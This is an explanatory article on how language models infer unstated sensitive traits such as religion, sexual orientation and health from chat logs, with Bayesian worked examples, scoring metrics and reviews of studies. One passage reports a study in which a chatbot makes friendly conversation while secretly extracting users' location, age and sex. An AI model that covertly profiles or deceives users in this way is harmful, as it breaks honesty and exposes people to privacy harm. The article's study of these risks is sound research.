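# How language models infer sensitive personal traits from what users ask

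## What it means to infer a trait from chat logs

Trait inference from chat logs means guessing a characteristic that a person has never stated, such as their religion, sexual orientation or health, from what they have typed to a chatbot. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost any request. People ask chatbots about taxes, rashes, quarrels and God, and the companies that run them usually keep the conversations. A language model can also read these stored conversations and write a profile of the user.

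An invented user in Leeds asks one Monday in February how to get through twelve hours of fasting at work without a headache. On Wednesday they ask for help wording a message to an aunt after a quarrel about who will feed the family on Friday evening. On Saturday they ask why they keep waking at half past four. Each question looks harmless alone, because dieters fast, most families quarrel, and plenty of people sleep badly. Together, in a year when Ramadan falls in February, the questions suggest a Muslim who gets up before dawn to eat. They also suggest, more weakly, someone under strain, since family conflict and broken sleep often go with anxiety. Either guess could be wrong. A nurse who is dieting, works early shifts and has quarrelled with an aunt could ask the same questions.

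### Disclosure, inference and the ground between them

Inference is a system's guess at a trait that the user has not stated. A user who writes "I am Muslim" has instead disclosed the trait. The difference matters most for sensitive traits, which are characteristics whose exposure can bring serious harm, such as religion, sexual orientation or health (data protection law has its own list). People can choose not to disclose a trait, and software can find and delete an outright statement, but neither remedy works well against inference. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond PII* that users have trouble noticing the risk of inference, and trouble redacting the text afterwards, because they never typed the sensitive fact.

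Real chat logs contain a lot of personal detail but few statements about the most sensitive traits. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed 1.24 million messages from complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of these messages, 34.5% contained personal information, much of it about work, study, habits and mood. Sexual orientation accounted for only 0.11% of the messages with personal information, or roughly 470, so anyone who wanted to know that trait for the donors in general would have to infer it.

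To measure inference alone, Zaman and Garimella removed every message that a language model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, marked as directly declaring an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used the same model to guess each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

A filter of this kind catches "as a single mother" but can miss many messages that come close to stating a trait. Someone who asks how to perform the dawn prayer, step by step, has nearly stated their religion, though a student of religion or someone about to marry into a Muslim family might ask the same thing. Language is the clearest case in the donated histories. The model placed most Brazilian users correctly, which Zaman and Garimella attribute to the users' Portuguese. Whether to count this as inference is partly subjective, and studies that define inference differently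 will report different success rates for what sounds like the same task.

People have long tried to guess an author's age or sex from their prose, but *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to examine at length how well off-the-shelf language models do it. It used 520 profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with comments only from 381 forums chosen as likely to reveal something personal. The researchers read the profiles and labelled whatever they could of eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They did not label religion, sexual orientation or health. Nine models then received the comments, without the forum names, and gave three ranked guesses for each attribute. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its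 three guesses 95.2% of the time. The savings in time and cost were as notable as the accuracy. The human labelling had taken 112 hours, while GPT-4 needed less than half an hour and about 20 dollars.

The labellers also scored each attribute from 1 to 5 for how hard it was to extract. Level 1 is direct disclosure, such as "I am 19 years old". Level 2 takes no real deduction. For example, "My wife and I are having our second child in April" shows that the writer is married. Level 3 takes some reasoning, and at levels 4 and 5 the labellers could use a search engine, for instance to work out which city has a particular street corner. Of the 1,184 labels, 872 (nearly three quarters) are at levels 1 and 2, so the headline figure mostly measures careful reading.

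GPT-4 seems to have inferred some traits that people had not stated. Staab and colleagues ran a commercial anonymiser over the comments and tested the model again on the five attributes the tool covered. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% at level 1, the easiest, but only from 78% to 64% at level 3. Deleting what people state does much less to stop a reader from working out traits they leave unstated, which is the proper subject of inference research. Level 5, the hardest, had only 23 labels, too few to show much either way.

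### Where inference happens, and who sees the result

Six kinds of system could guess a trait from the Leeds user's questions, and they differ a good deal in who can see the guess.

The nearest is the chatbot's own language model. As it composes a reply, it forms a user model, which is a representation of the user in its internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). Researchers with access to the network can extract parts of this representation, but nobody reads it in ordinary use. The user sees only its effects, for instance if the answer about early waking mentions the pre-dawn meal, which might make it a better answer. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026) treats inference as both central to personalising replies and a privacy risk. The Leeds user could want personalised replies without the privacy risk.

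An assistant stores some of what it gathers about a user as memory, which is a set of notes it can use in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) found that, in a sample of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, the system had created 96% without the user asking. Users can read a summary of these notes, but it may leave out details, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

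Safety and age classifiers are separate programs that sort accounts or messages into categories. OpenAI began rolling out an age classifier in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include the age of the account, the hours when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. A more recent help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. Users can see in their account settings whether they have been classified as under 18. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, but they can receive a notification if the system detects signs of acute distress, so a guess about the teenager's state of mind can reach them. An adult misclassified as a teenager has to send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, to correct the error.

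According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company's systems match ads to what a user is discussing and, in some cases, to past chats and memory, while advertisers receive only aggregate counts of views and clicks. An account that the age classifier places under 18 gets no ads, so the ad system relies on another system's guess about the user.

Usage analytics is the analysis of many users' conversations to learn how people use a product. The results go to the company's staff and sometimes to the public. They are normally statements about groups, such as the share of conversations about sleep. A system still has to process individual conversations to produce them, and users seldom learn how theirs were categorized.

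Lastly, the inference can happen outside the company. Zaman and Garimella note that companies share logs with researchers, release them as public datasets, and retain them under court orders, usually after removing names and other identifiers. Anyone who holds such a file can run any model over it and keep the result, and the user has no settings page to check. An outsider can also run the chatbot itself. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to find out the user's location, age and sex. A real user would see only the friendly conversation. Over 224 conversations with simulated users, GPT-4 in this role got 59% of these traits right on its first guess.

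### How to score a guess

Suppose a system reads the logs of 100 users and flags those it takes to have some trait. Ten of them really have it.

| | Has the trait | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the user | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| System does not flag the user | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the population that has the trait (here 10 in 100, or 10%). Positive predictive value, which many papers call precision, is the share of flagged users who have the trait (6 of 12, or 50%). Recall is the share of users with the trait whom the system flags (6 of 10, or 60%).

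Accuracy is the share of all 100 users whom the system gets right, which is 6 plus 84, or 90%. A program that never flags anybody is also 90% accurate, because it is right about the 90 users without the trait, but it finds none of the ten who have it. Half of the first system's flags are wrong. Positive predictive value matters most for a user who would suffer from the label. Recall matters more to someone who has the trait and hopes to keep it private, or to a service that wants to find users in distress.

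The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and it is low if either one is low. For the ten users with the trait, it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1, or 0.55. The same formula gives 0.94 for the ninety without it. Weighted F1 averages the groups' scores by size: 0.1 × 0.55 plus 0.9 × 0.94, which is 0.90. The program that never flags anybody scores 0 for the small group and 0.95 for the large one, so its weighted F1 is 0.85. The two programs differ by only 0.05 because the large group dominates the average.

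A weighted F1 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In Zaman and Garimella's study, 697 of the 1,057 users were men, so answering "male" every time would have scored 0.52. The model improved on that with 0.76, but it correctly identified only half of the women, compared with 89% of the men. On age, it scored 0.51 against a baseline of 0.23, but it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group.

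An accuracy figure can also mislead unless it is reported with the share of attributes the model tried to guess. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had language models act out 240 conversations based on the profiles of real survey respondents, then asked GPT-5.4 to infer 21 attributes from each transcript. When the model made a guess, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, but it guessed only 43% of the attributes, so it got about 33% of the full set right. The study doesn't report the accuracy of always picking the most common answer, so it is hard to say how much of the 76.5% came from the conversations. Allowing three guesses per attribute raised accuracy to 94.3%, partly because one attribute was a distress scale with only three levels, where, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, three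 different guesses always include the right answer.

Abstention, or declining to assign a trait when the evidence is insufficient, is often the right answer, and a fair test has to include cases that call for it. The Reddit test included almost none. Its 520 profiles and eight attributes allowed 4,160 possible guesses, but GPT-4's 85.5% score covers only the 1,066 for which a human reader had found an answer and felt reasonably sure of it. The score doesn't measure what GPT-4 would have guessed for the other three quarters, or how often it would have declined to guess.

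## How topics add up to a guess, and three ways the guess goes wrong

Most topics are weak evidence about the person who raises them, and a guess from chat logs usually rests on several. The correct way to combine them is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability as evidence arrives.

The rule is easiest to apply with odds. If 2% of a town's residents are Muslim, the odds that a resident picked at random is Muslim are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. These are the prior odds, which express the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a topic is the chance that a Muslim resident asks about it, divided by the chance that any other resident does. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the evidence, called the posterior odds:

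posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each further topic multiplies the odds by its own ratio, as long as the topics are independent within each group, which they often aren't.

### An invented town

In an invented example, a town has 10,000 residents, of whom 200 are Muslim and 9,800 are not. One spring, 50 of the Muslims (25%) and 49 of the others (0.5%) ask a chatbot about Ramadan fasting hours. Of the 99 people who asked, 50 are Muslim, so the probability that someone who asked is Muslim is about 51%. Odds give the same answer. The prior odds that a resident is Muslim are 1 to 49, and Muslims are 50 times as likely to ask, which makes the odds 50 to 49 for someone who asked. The probability is only about half because the town has 49 times as many non-Muslims as Muslims, though many readers would take the question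 as settling the matter.

Now suppose that a Muslim resident is 20 times as likely as another resident to ask about halal recipes. If someone asks both questions, multiplying again gives odds of 1,000 to 49, or about a 95% chance that the person is Muslim.

That second step is valid only if the ratio of 20 still holds among people who have already asked about fasting hours, and it may not. Many of the 49 non-Muslims who asked could be expecting a Muslim colleague for dinner, and would need to know both when the guest can eat and what to cook. If 18 of those 49 and 20 of the 50 Muslims also ask about halal recipes, then 20 of the 38 people who asked both questions are Muslim, or about 53%. The second question barely changes the guess, because its ratio among people who asked about fasting hours is about 1.1.

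### Three errors

A system can go wrong on the fasting question alone in three ways.

| How the system reasons | Prior odds used | Ratio used | Probability that the user is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 to 49 | 50 | 51% |
| Stereotype error | 1 to 49 | 500 | 91% |
| Base-rate neglect | 1 to 1 | 50 | 98% |
| Majority default | 1 to 49 | 1 | 2% |

Stereotype error means treating a topic as stronger evidence of group membership than it is, so the ratio is too high. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes how people exaggerate in this way. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Because red hair is distinctive of the group, it comes to mind easily and seems more common among them than it is.

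Base-rate neglect means ignoring how rare a trait is when judging what the evidence shows. In the table, the system behaves as if half the town were Muslim. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found the same mistake, to varying degrees, in many surgeons' answers. In its example, a patient with a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone has a scan that catches 85% of fractures and correctly clears 75% of patients without one. A positive result raises the patient's chance of a fracture only to about 15%. The problem gets worse as the trait gets rarer, and very few of a chatbot's users are in a suicidal crisis, for example. The right base rate can also be hard to find. A town's chatbot users may be younger than its residents, and the system may not know which town a user lives in.

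Majority default means assigning someone to the most common or socially dominant group when there is no evidence about that individual. For example, a system labels someone who has only asked about a leaking boiler "not Muslim", or perhaps "Christian", when it could have abstained. The default does more harm if the system keeps it after getting evidence, as in the table, where the fasting question doesn't change the guess. The dominant group is not always the most common one. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025), the models' default replies most resembled their replies for middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born and Caucasian personas, among others.

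### Linked topics and questions for other people

A system can have the right base rate and the right ratio for each topic and still guess wrong. One way, as in the dinner host example, is to treat correlated topics as independent. Correlated topics are common in chat logs because one event in a person's life tends to prompt several questions. The Leeds user's questions about fasting and early waking may have a single cause. If they do, a system that multiplies a separate ratio for each topic overstates the evidence.

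The guess can also go wrong when a model assumes that every question is about the person asking it. A caterer may ask about halal recipes for work, a teacher about fasting hours when planning an exam timetable, and a novelist about almost any subject for a book. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) classified health conversations from real users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by whose health they concerned. Only 46% to 64% were about the user's own health, depending on the country. The rest included conversations classified as "unknown" as well as those about other people. Questions on behalf of a dependent were uncommon overall, but in Nigeria they made up 11% of women's health conversations and 1% of men's. A system that assumes every symptom is the user's own will therefore make more mistakes about women there.

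A larger sample of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot shows a similar pattern. According to Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026), researchers analysed more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Roughly one in seven conversations about symptoms or managing a condition were on behalf of someone else, often a child, an ageing parent or a partner.

A topic can reveal only so much about a user, because people sometimes ask on someone else's behalf. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about the dose of a certain psychiatric drug take it themselves, and the rest ask for a relative or a patient. The question alone then justifies at most 60% confidence that the user takes the drug. A more detailed question about the dose wouldn't necessarily justify more, because carers ask detailed questions too.

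Language models can also mix up two people even when the conversation makes clear that there are two. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), one simulated person asked a model about another. When the model had only the speaker's profile, about 29% of its replies used the speaker's attributes and none of the other person's. Without any profile, less than 3% did. Giving the model both profiles lowered the 29% to between 6% and 9%, but the model also revealed far more of the absent person's private details.

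### Why a sound guess can fail most of a minority

A system can avoid all of these mistakes and still be wrong about most Muslims in the invented town. Suppose it uses only the fasting question and gives each resident the more likely label. It applies the label "Muslim" to the 99 people who asked about fasting hours and "not Muslim" to everyone else. It is right about 9,801 of the 10,000 residents, or 98%. But it is wrong about 75% of the Muslims, because 150 of the 200 never asked the question, compared with only 0.5% of everyone else.

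The system could not have made a better guess for those 150 people, because it couldn't distinguish them from other residents who hadn't asked, only about 1.5% of whom are Muslim. Requiring more certainty makes the imbalance worse. If the system labels someone Muslim only when the probability is at least 90%, and it handles the linked questions correctly, it labels nobody and misses every Muslim in the town.

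Whether this hurts the people it misses depends on how someone uses the guess. A Muslim who wants recipes without pork is slightly inconvenienced, while one who fears exposure may be glad of the mistake. The system could also keep the probability and assign no label, which would describe the 150 more accurately than calling them non-Muslim.

### Whether an accurate generalisation is a stereotype

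The fasting question's ratio of 50 is assumed to be accurate in this example. Scholars disagree about whether relying on an accurate generalisation like this is stereotyping.

In everyday speech, "stereotype" implies a mistake. The philosopher Erin Beeghly calls the view that stereotypes are false or inaccurate the "falsity hypothesis", and argues for abandoning it in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*. She thinks people who care about social justice should be pleased to see it go. The psychologist Lee Jussim objects to it on logical grounds in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. If only inaccurate beliefs count as stereotypes, researchers have to show that a belief is inaccurate before they can call it one. They have rarely done so, which would leave few known stereotypes.

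Jussim also makes the stronger claim that people's beliefs about groups are largely accurate. Bian and Cimpian (2017), in *Are stereotypes accurate?*, reply that this conflates generic beliefs, such as "Muslims fast in Ramadan", which give no proportion, with statistical beliefs, such as "Four in five Muslim adults in this town fast", which a survey could check. People readily accept generic statements that have many exceptions, so it is often unclear what would make one accurate.

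Some definitions of a stereotype use criteria other than accuracy. The philosopher Lawrence Blum defines stereotypes as widely held and widely recognised images of socially salient groups. The link between Muslims and fasting would seem to qualify. If a model learned that people who ask about a certain bus route are unusually likely to be Muslim, that association would not qualify, however strong it was.

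Whether a chatbot passes a test depends on which definition the tester uses. A chatbot that gives the fasting question its true ratio of 50 fails if the definition covers any guess from group associations, but passes if it covers only exaggerated ones. To use the second definition, the tester has to know the true ratio. That definition is easier to apply consistently, but it doesn't cover a fair complaint from the dinner host, who is treated as a Muslim on evidence that is accurate about other people.

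### Do language models exaggerate group differences?

Language models have exaggerated group differences in several experiments, but few of these experiments asked a model to infer a person's group from a topic.

Jeoung and colleagues asked six language models to place the US Republican and Democratic parties on the scales of ten survey questions about policy, such as whether government or private insurance should pay for health care. They compared the answers with where each party's supporters had placed themselves. People who had answered the same question about the parties overstated the gap between them by 44% of its true size, by the study's estimate. The language models overstated it by between 59% (Llama 3 8B) and 166% (GPT-3.5 and Gemini), with large variation between questions. Warning the models about the bias, or asking them to give reasons, reduced a related measure of exaggeration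 in most cases. The models are now old, and the study tested guesses from party to opinion, whereas a guess from chat logs goes from opinion to party. But a model that overstates how far groups differ will probably also overstate how much an opinion reveals.

Models may also assume differences between groups that do not exist, rather than exaggerate real ones. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and models interpret ambiguous material and compared their beliefs about how other groups would interpret it. People exaggerated real differences between groups, while the models produced stereotypes that were not tied to those differences. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models were more prone than people to see patterns that were not there, including in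 a task about minority communities. If models do the same with chat topics, some of their ratios will have no factual basis, and scaling them down will not be enough to correct them.

Models can also treat a clue as conclusive. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models' median estimates of the probability that the man was the doctor were about 73% and 67%, respectively. When told that one of the two had performed surgery, both models revised their estimates nearly as Bayes' rule requires, given their other answers. But in at least 99% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, whereas people in an earlier version of the experiment tended to allow for some. If no nurses perform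 surgery, the likelihood ratio is infinite and the base rate no longer matters. Similarly, a model that assumed only Muslims ask about fasting would be certain, wrongly, that the dinner host was Muslim.

Vitali and Banaji also had the models rate an imagined person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On seven-point scales for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, people gave median ratings of 3 to 4, GPT-4o gave 2 and Claude gave 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used base rates for men and women themselves. The charge against the models is weaker than it looks, because they had estimated that no nurse ever performs surgery. If that is true, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and the imagined person is wrong.

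### Do they use base rates?

The best-known test of base-rate neglect comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They gave people a character sketch of someone drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, telling some that 70 of the group were engineers and others that 30 were. The sketch's true likelihood ratio is unknown, but it is the same in both versions, so it cancels out when they are compared. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) calculates that the odds of the person being an engineer should be 5.44 times higher with 70 engineers than with 30. The subjects took little or no notice of the mix.

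People did somewhat better than that in a larger, more recent sample. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) gave the problem to more than 2,000 people, whose average probability was 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. This roughly doubled the odds, but full use of the base rate would have raised the probability from 52% to about 86%.

Larger language models mostly get such questions right. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put ten classic questions about beliefs, including this one, to twelve models. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. But *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, and evidence that both people and models improve when the problem gives counts of people instead of percentages. These problems have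 been in textbooks for decades, so correct answers may partly reflect familiarity. Outside the classic puzzles, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models were close to perfect overall, but their errors clustered in questions that needed Bayesian reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge.

A model can also be consistent without being right. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate the probability of various state results in the 2020 US presidential election while role-playing 553 people who had answered the same questions. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite nearly always added up to 100%, and it made fewer kinds of error than the people had. But a model could pass this test and still badly misjudge how many Muslims live in a town.

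Much of the error may come from the model's starting guess, or prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips and asked them to predict more. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule as the flips accumulated, and their errors came mainly from poor priors. Enough flips can correct a bad prior, but a chat log may contain only two revealing questions, which may be too few to do so.

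### Do they learn from what a user does?

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking test that comes closer to ordinary chatbot use. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The researchers then test the model on new sets of flights. Random guessing would score 33%. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly scored 58% after one round and 81% after five.

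The language models learned much less. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and Llama 3 70B from 45% to 58%. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above chance. People who played the assistant for a smaller set of users went from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* attributes part of the problem to rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This resembles majority default, because the model bases its guess mostly on people in general rather than on the user.

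Training improved Gemma's accuracy a great deal. It reached 76% after learning to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes, but only 61% after training on the user's true choices, perhaps because a model trained only on right answers never learns when to be unsure. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same models and found that the one trained on true choices held more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. Inaccurate recommendations are therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred little about the user.

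Bayes' rule also gives the same answer regardless of the order of the evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the order affected models' decisions about whether to convict a defendant, even when the prompt told them to update by Bayes' rule. If the same happens with chat logs, a user who asks about Ramadan in the first conversation could get a different profile from one who asks the same questions in reverse order.

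The newest models handle linked evidence well, at least when they are told about the links. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source shared errors, and stated the exact figures in the prompt. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 at a low level of dependence, and only one if they are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched these values almost exactly.

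Two cheaper models were less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5, running without extended reasoning, counted three copies of a report as about 2.9 independent reports. Starting from even odds, that would make it about 86% confident when 65% is correct. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior, giving the evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it should have. Telling the models to count each source only once made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. It also made Opus and Sol, which had been nearly perfect, clearly worse on independent reports.

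The prompts in this experiment stated the base rate, the reliability of each report and the strength of the links. A model reading a chat log has none of these figures, and a user who asks about fasting hours and halal recipes may never mention that the questions are for a colleague who is coming to dinner.

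## Sexual orientation: evidence from likes, posts and searches

Few researchers have tested whether a system can infer someone's sexual orientation from chatbot logs. Most of the evidence comes from other data, especially Facebook likes.

Zaman and Garimella asked 212 of the Indians who donated their ChatGPT histories about religion, caste, education, income and voting, but had no data on any donor's sexual orientation. Even with that data, the samples would have been small. If 5% of people are gay, the 1,057 donors would include about 53 gay people, and the 212 would include about 11. Asking about orientation can also put people at risk in Nigeria and Pakistan, where gay sex is a crime. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer test that covers ten sensitive attributes, but all ten concern health, religion or money.

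*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) used a language model to read the descriptions that users write when they create characters on Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented personalities. The model was right every time a description gave the character's sexual identity, and 98% of the time when it gave none. However, the model was identifying stated orientations rather than inferring them, and a fictional character's orientation may differ from the user's.

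*Language Models Model Us* (eggsyntax, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. It gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words of each person's essays from the dating site OkCupid and asked whether the writer was straight, bisexual or gay. The model was right 67% of the time. By the post's figures, calling everyone straight would have been right 93% of the time, though another score in the post implies about 83%. On either figure, at least about half of the model's mistakes must have come from calling straight people gay or bisexual.

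The essays did contain some signal. When eggsyntax rescaled the model's probabilities to match the actual outcomes, the error score fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Ignoring the essays and using each group's share of the population as the probability for everyone would have scored 0.29. This looks like base-rate neglect, since the model seems to have found real clues but given them far too much weight.

The test was in one way easier than reading a chat log, because people write dating essays about themselves and eggsyntax did not remove statements of orientation. But a comment under *Language Models Model Us* suggests that developers' efforts to remove bias from models could hide some of what the models can infer, which may have made the test harder.

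Some models also overrepresent sexual minorities when they invent people. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini made up people and gave each an orientation. In one version of the task, 93% of 500 men were gay or bisexual, while 89% of 500 women were bisexual and none were lesbian. The other three models in the study also produced mostly sexual minorities. Inventing a character is a different task from judging a user, and a model may favor variety when doing it. But a model that used those proportions as its prior would be wrong about most people.

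### What Facebook likes revealed

The best-measured result comes from *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which studied 58,466 volunteers in the United States. They had used a Facebook app called myPersonality and shared their profiles and their likes, which could be for bands, films, brands, campaigns or jokes. Half of the volunteers had 68 likes or fewer.

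The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 likes, marking 1 if the person had liked the item and 0 if not. They then compressed the columns into 100 summary dimensions by grouping likes that tend to occur together, but kept only 30 for orientation because they had orientation labels for fewer users. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to weight the dimensions, and tested it on people left out of the training data.

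The researchers took orientation labels from the "Interested in" field on Facebook profiles and counted users as gay if they were interested only in people of their own sex, which applied to 4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women. Bisexual users had no separate label. The study therefore covers people who had stated their orientation on Facebook. People who hide their orientation may also avoid likes that hint at it, so the model could be less accurate for those whom exposure would harm most.

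Kosinski and colleagues reported their results as AUC ("area under the curve"). For men's sexual orientation, this is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen gay man higher than a randomly chosen straight man. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The model reached 0.88 for men's orientation and 0.75 for women's. It reached 0.82 for telling Christians from Muslims, among 18,833 users who had given one of those religions.

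Few of the predictions relied on likes that were openly about being gay, since fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked pages such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage". The model relied mostly on likes that were less informative than these but more popular, such as Britney Spears and the television series *Desperate Housewives*. Among men, liking the musical *Wicked* or Mac Cosmetics was a good predictor of being gay, while liking the rap group Wu-Tang Clan or "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" suggested that a user was straight. A gay user who avoided every explicitly gay page might therefore still have been easy to identify.

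### What an AUC of 0.88 means for one man

According to the paper's abstract, the model correctly discriminates between gay and straight men "in 88% of cases". Each "case" is a pair already known to contain one gay man and one straight man, so the figure does not mean that the model is right about 88% of men. Nobody using such a system on real customers or citizens would have that information.

Estimating how many men would be classified correctly requires an extra assumption, usually that the scores of gay men and straight men follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUC of 0.88 means that the two groups' averages are about 1.66 standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies about 80% of each group correctly.

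Applied to 1,000 men, of whom 50 (5%) are gay, that cut-off flags 40 of the gay men (80%) and 190 of the 950 straight men (20%). Only 40 of the 230 flagged men, or about 17%, are gay. A flag is four times as likely for a gay man as for a straight one, so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds that a man is gay from 1:19 to 4:19. A program that labelled every man straight would classify 95% of the men correctly, compared with 80% for this system.

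The same calculation gives lower or slightly higher figures for the study's other results, depending on the AUC and the base rate.

| Trait the system looks for | AUC | Share of each group classified correctly | Assumed base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay, among men | 0.88 | 80% | 5% | 17% |
| Gay, among women | 0.75 | 68% | 5% | 10% |
| Muslim, among Christians and Muslims | 0.82 | 74% | 10% | 24% |

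The 10% in the last row is the share of Muslims in the study's sample. Real users also include people of other religions and people with no religion, and the study does not show how the model would have scored them.

A system can be more cautious. If it raises the cut-off until it flags only 1% of straight men, it flags 9 or 10 of them and about 13 of the gay men, so about 57% of its flags are right. But it now misses 37 of the 50 gay men. (This figure depends more heavily on the bell curves being accurate, because it comes from their tails.)

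An advertiser might find a list useful if 17% of the men on it are gay, since that is more than three times the share in the population, but the label is probably wrong for any one man on the list.

### Posts, searches and adverts

Studies of written text have mostly looked at other traits. The 2018 systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found only seven studies that inferred sexual orientation from online traces. Two used Facebook likes, two used friendship networks, and the other three used profile details, location check-ins and images from a dating site. None used the text of posts or search queries.

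Newer work on Reddit has not filled the gap. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on more than a million comments to predict gender, age, country and personality type. Compared with always guessing the most common answer, the classifiers improved F1, averaged equally over the groups, by an average of about 0.25 for gender and for being American, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for the personality traits.

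Those gains are smaller than they look. In an evenly split group, a coin toss would score about 0.17 above that baseline. Agarwalla and Sayer had also searched for promising combinations of forum and trait before running the final test, so the averages leave out many weaker ones. Some comments also stated the answer, as in "I'm a single male". A forum's topic was a poor guide to what its comments revealed, which fits the Facebook results. Forums about feminism, for example, were not especially good for predicting gender.

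Language models can infer traits from a combination of likes and posts without special training. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson had people spend at least five minutes on a simulated social network, then gave their profiles and activity to GPT-4o. The study did not test sexual orientation, but the model correctly inferred gender for 78% of participants and age group for 43%. More active participants rated the inferences only slightly higher, and this trend broke down among the most active, who often liked many posts in quick bursts.

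Kosinski and colleagues had argued that search queries, browsing histories and purchases resemble likes, so they should allow similar predictions. A study described in *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a 2022 survey, gives this some support. It trained models on Facebook likes and used them to predict people's age, gender, religion and political views from their search queries. The survey does not list sexual orientation among the predicted traits.

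The argument may also work less well for chatbots, because liking a page expresses approval, whereas someone may ask a question only because they need the answer. A mother whose son has just come out might ask a chatbot many questions about being gay, but she would be less likely to like "Being Gay" on Facebook.

Adverts are a less obvious source, because users do not choose them. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, removed options that let advertisers target people by sensitive categories, including sexual orientation, religion, health causes and political beliefs. But its systems still select adverts for each person, partly by predicting which ones that person will respond to, and the selection can correlate with private traits even when no advertiser targets them.

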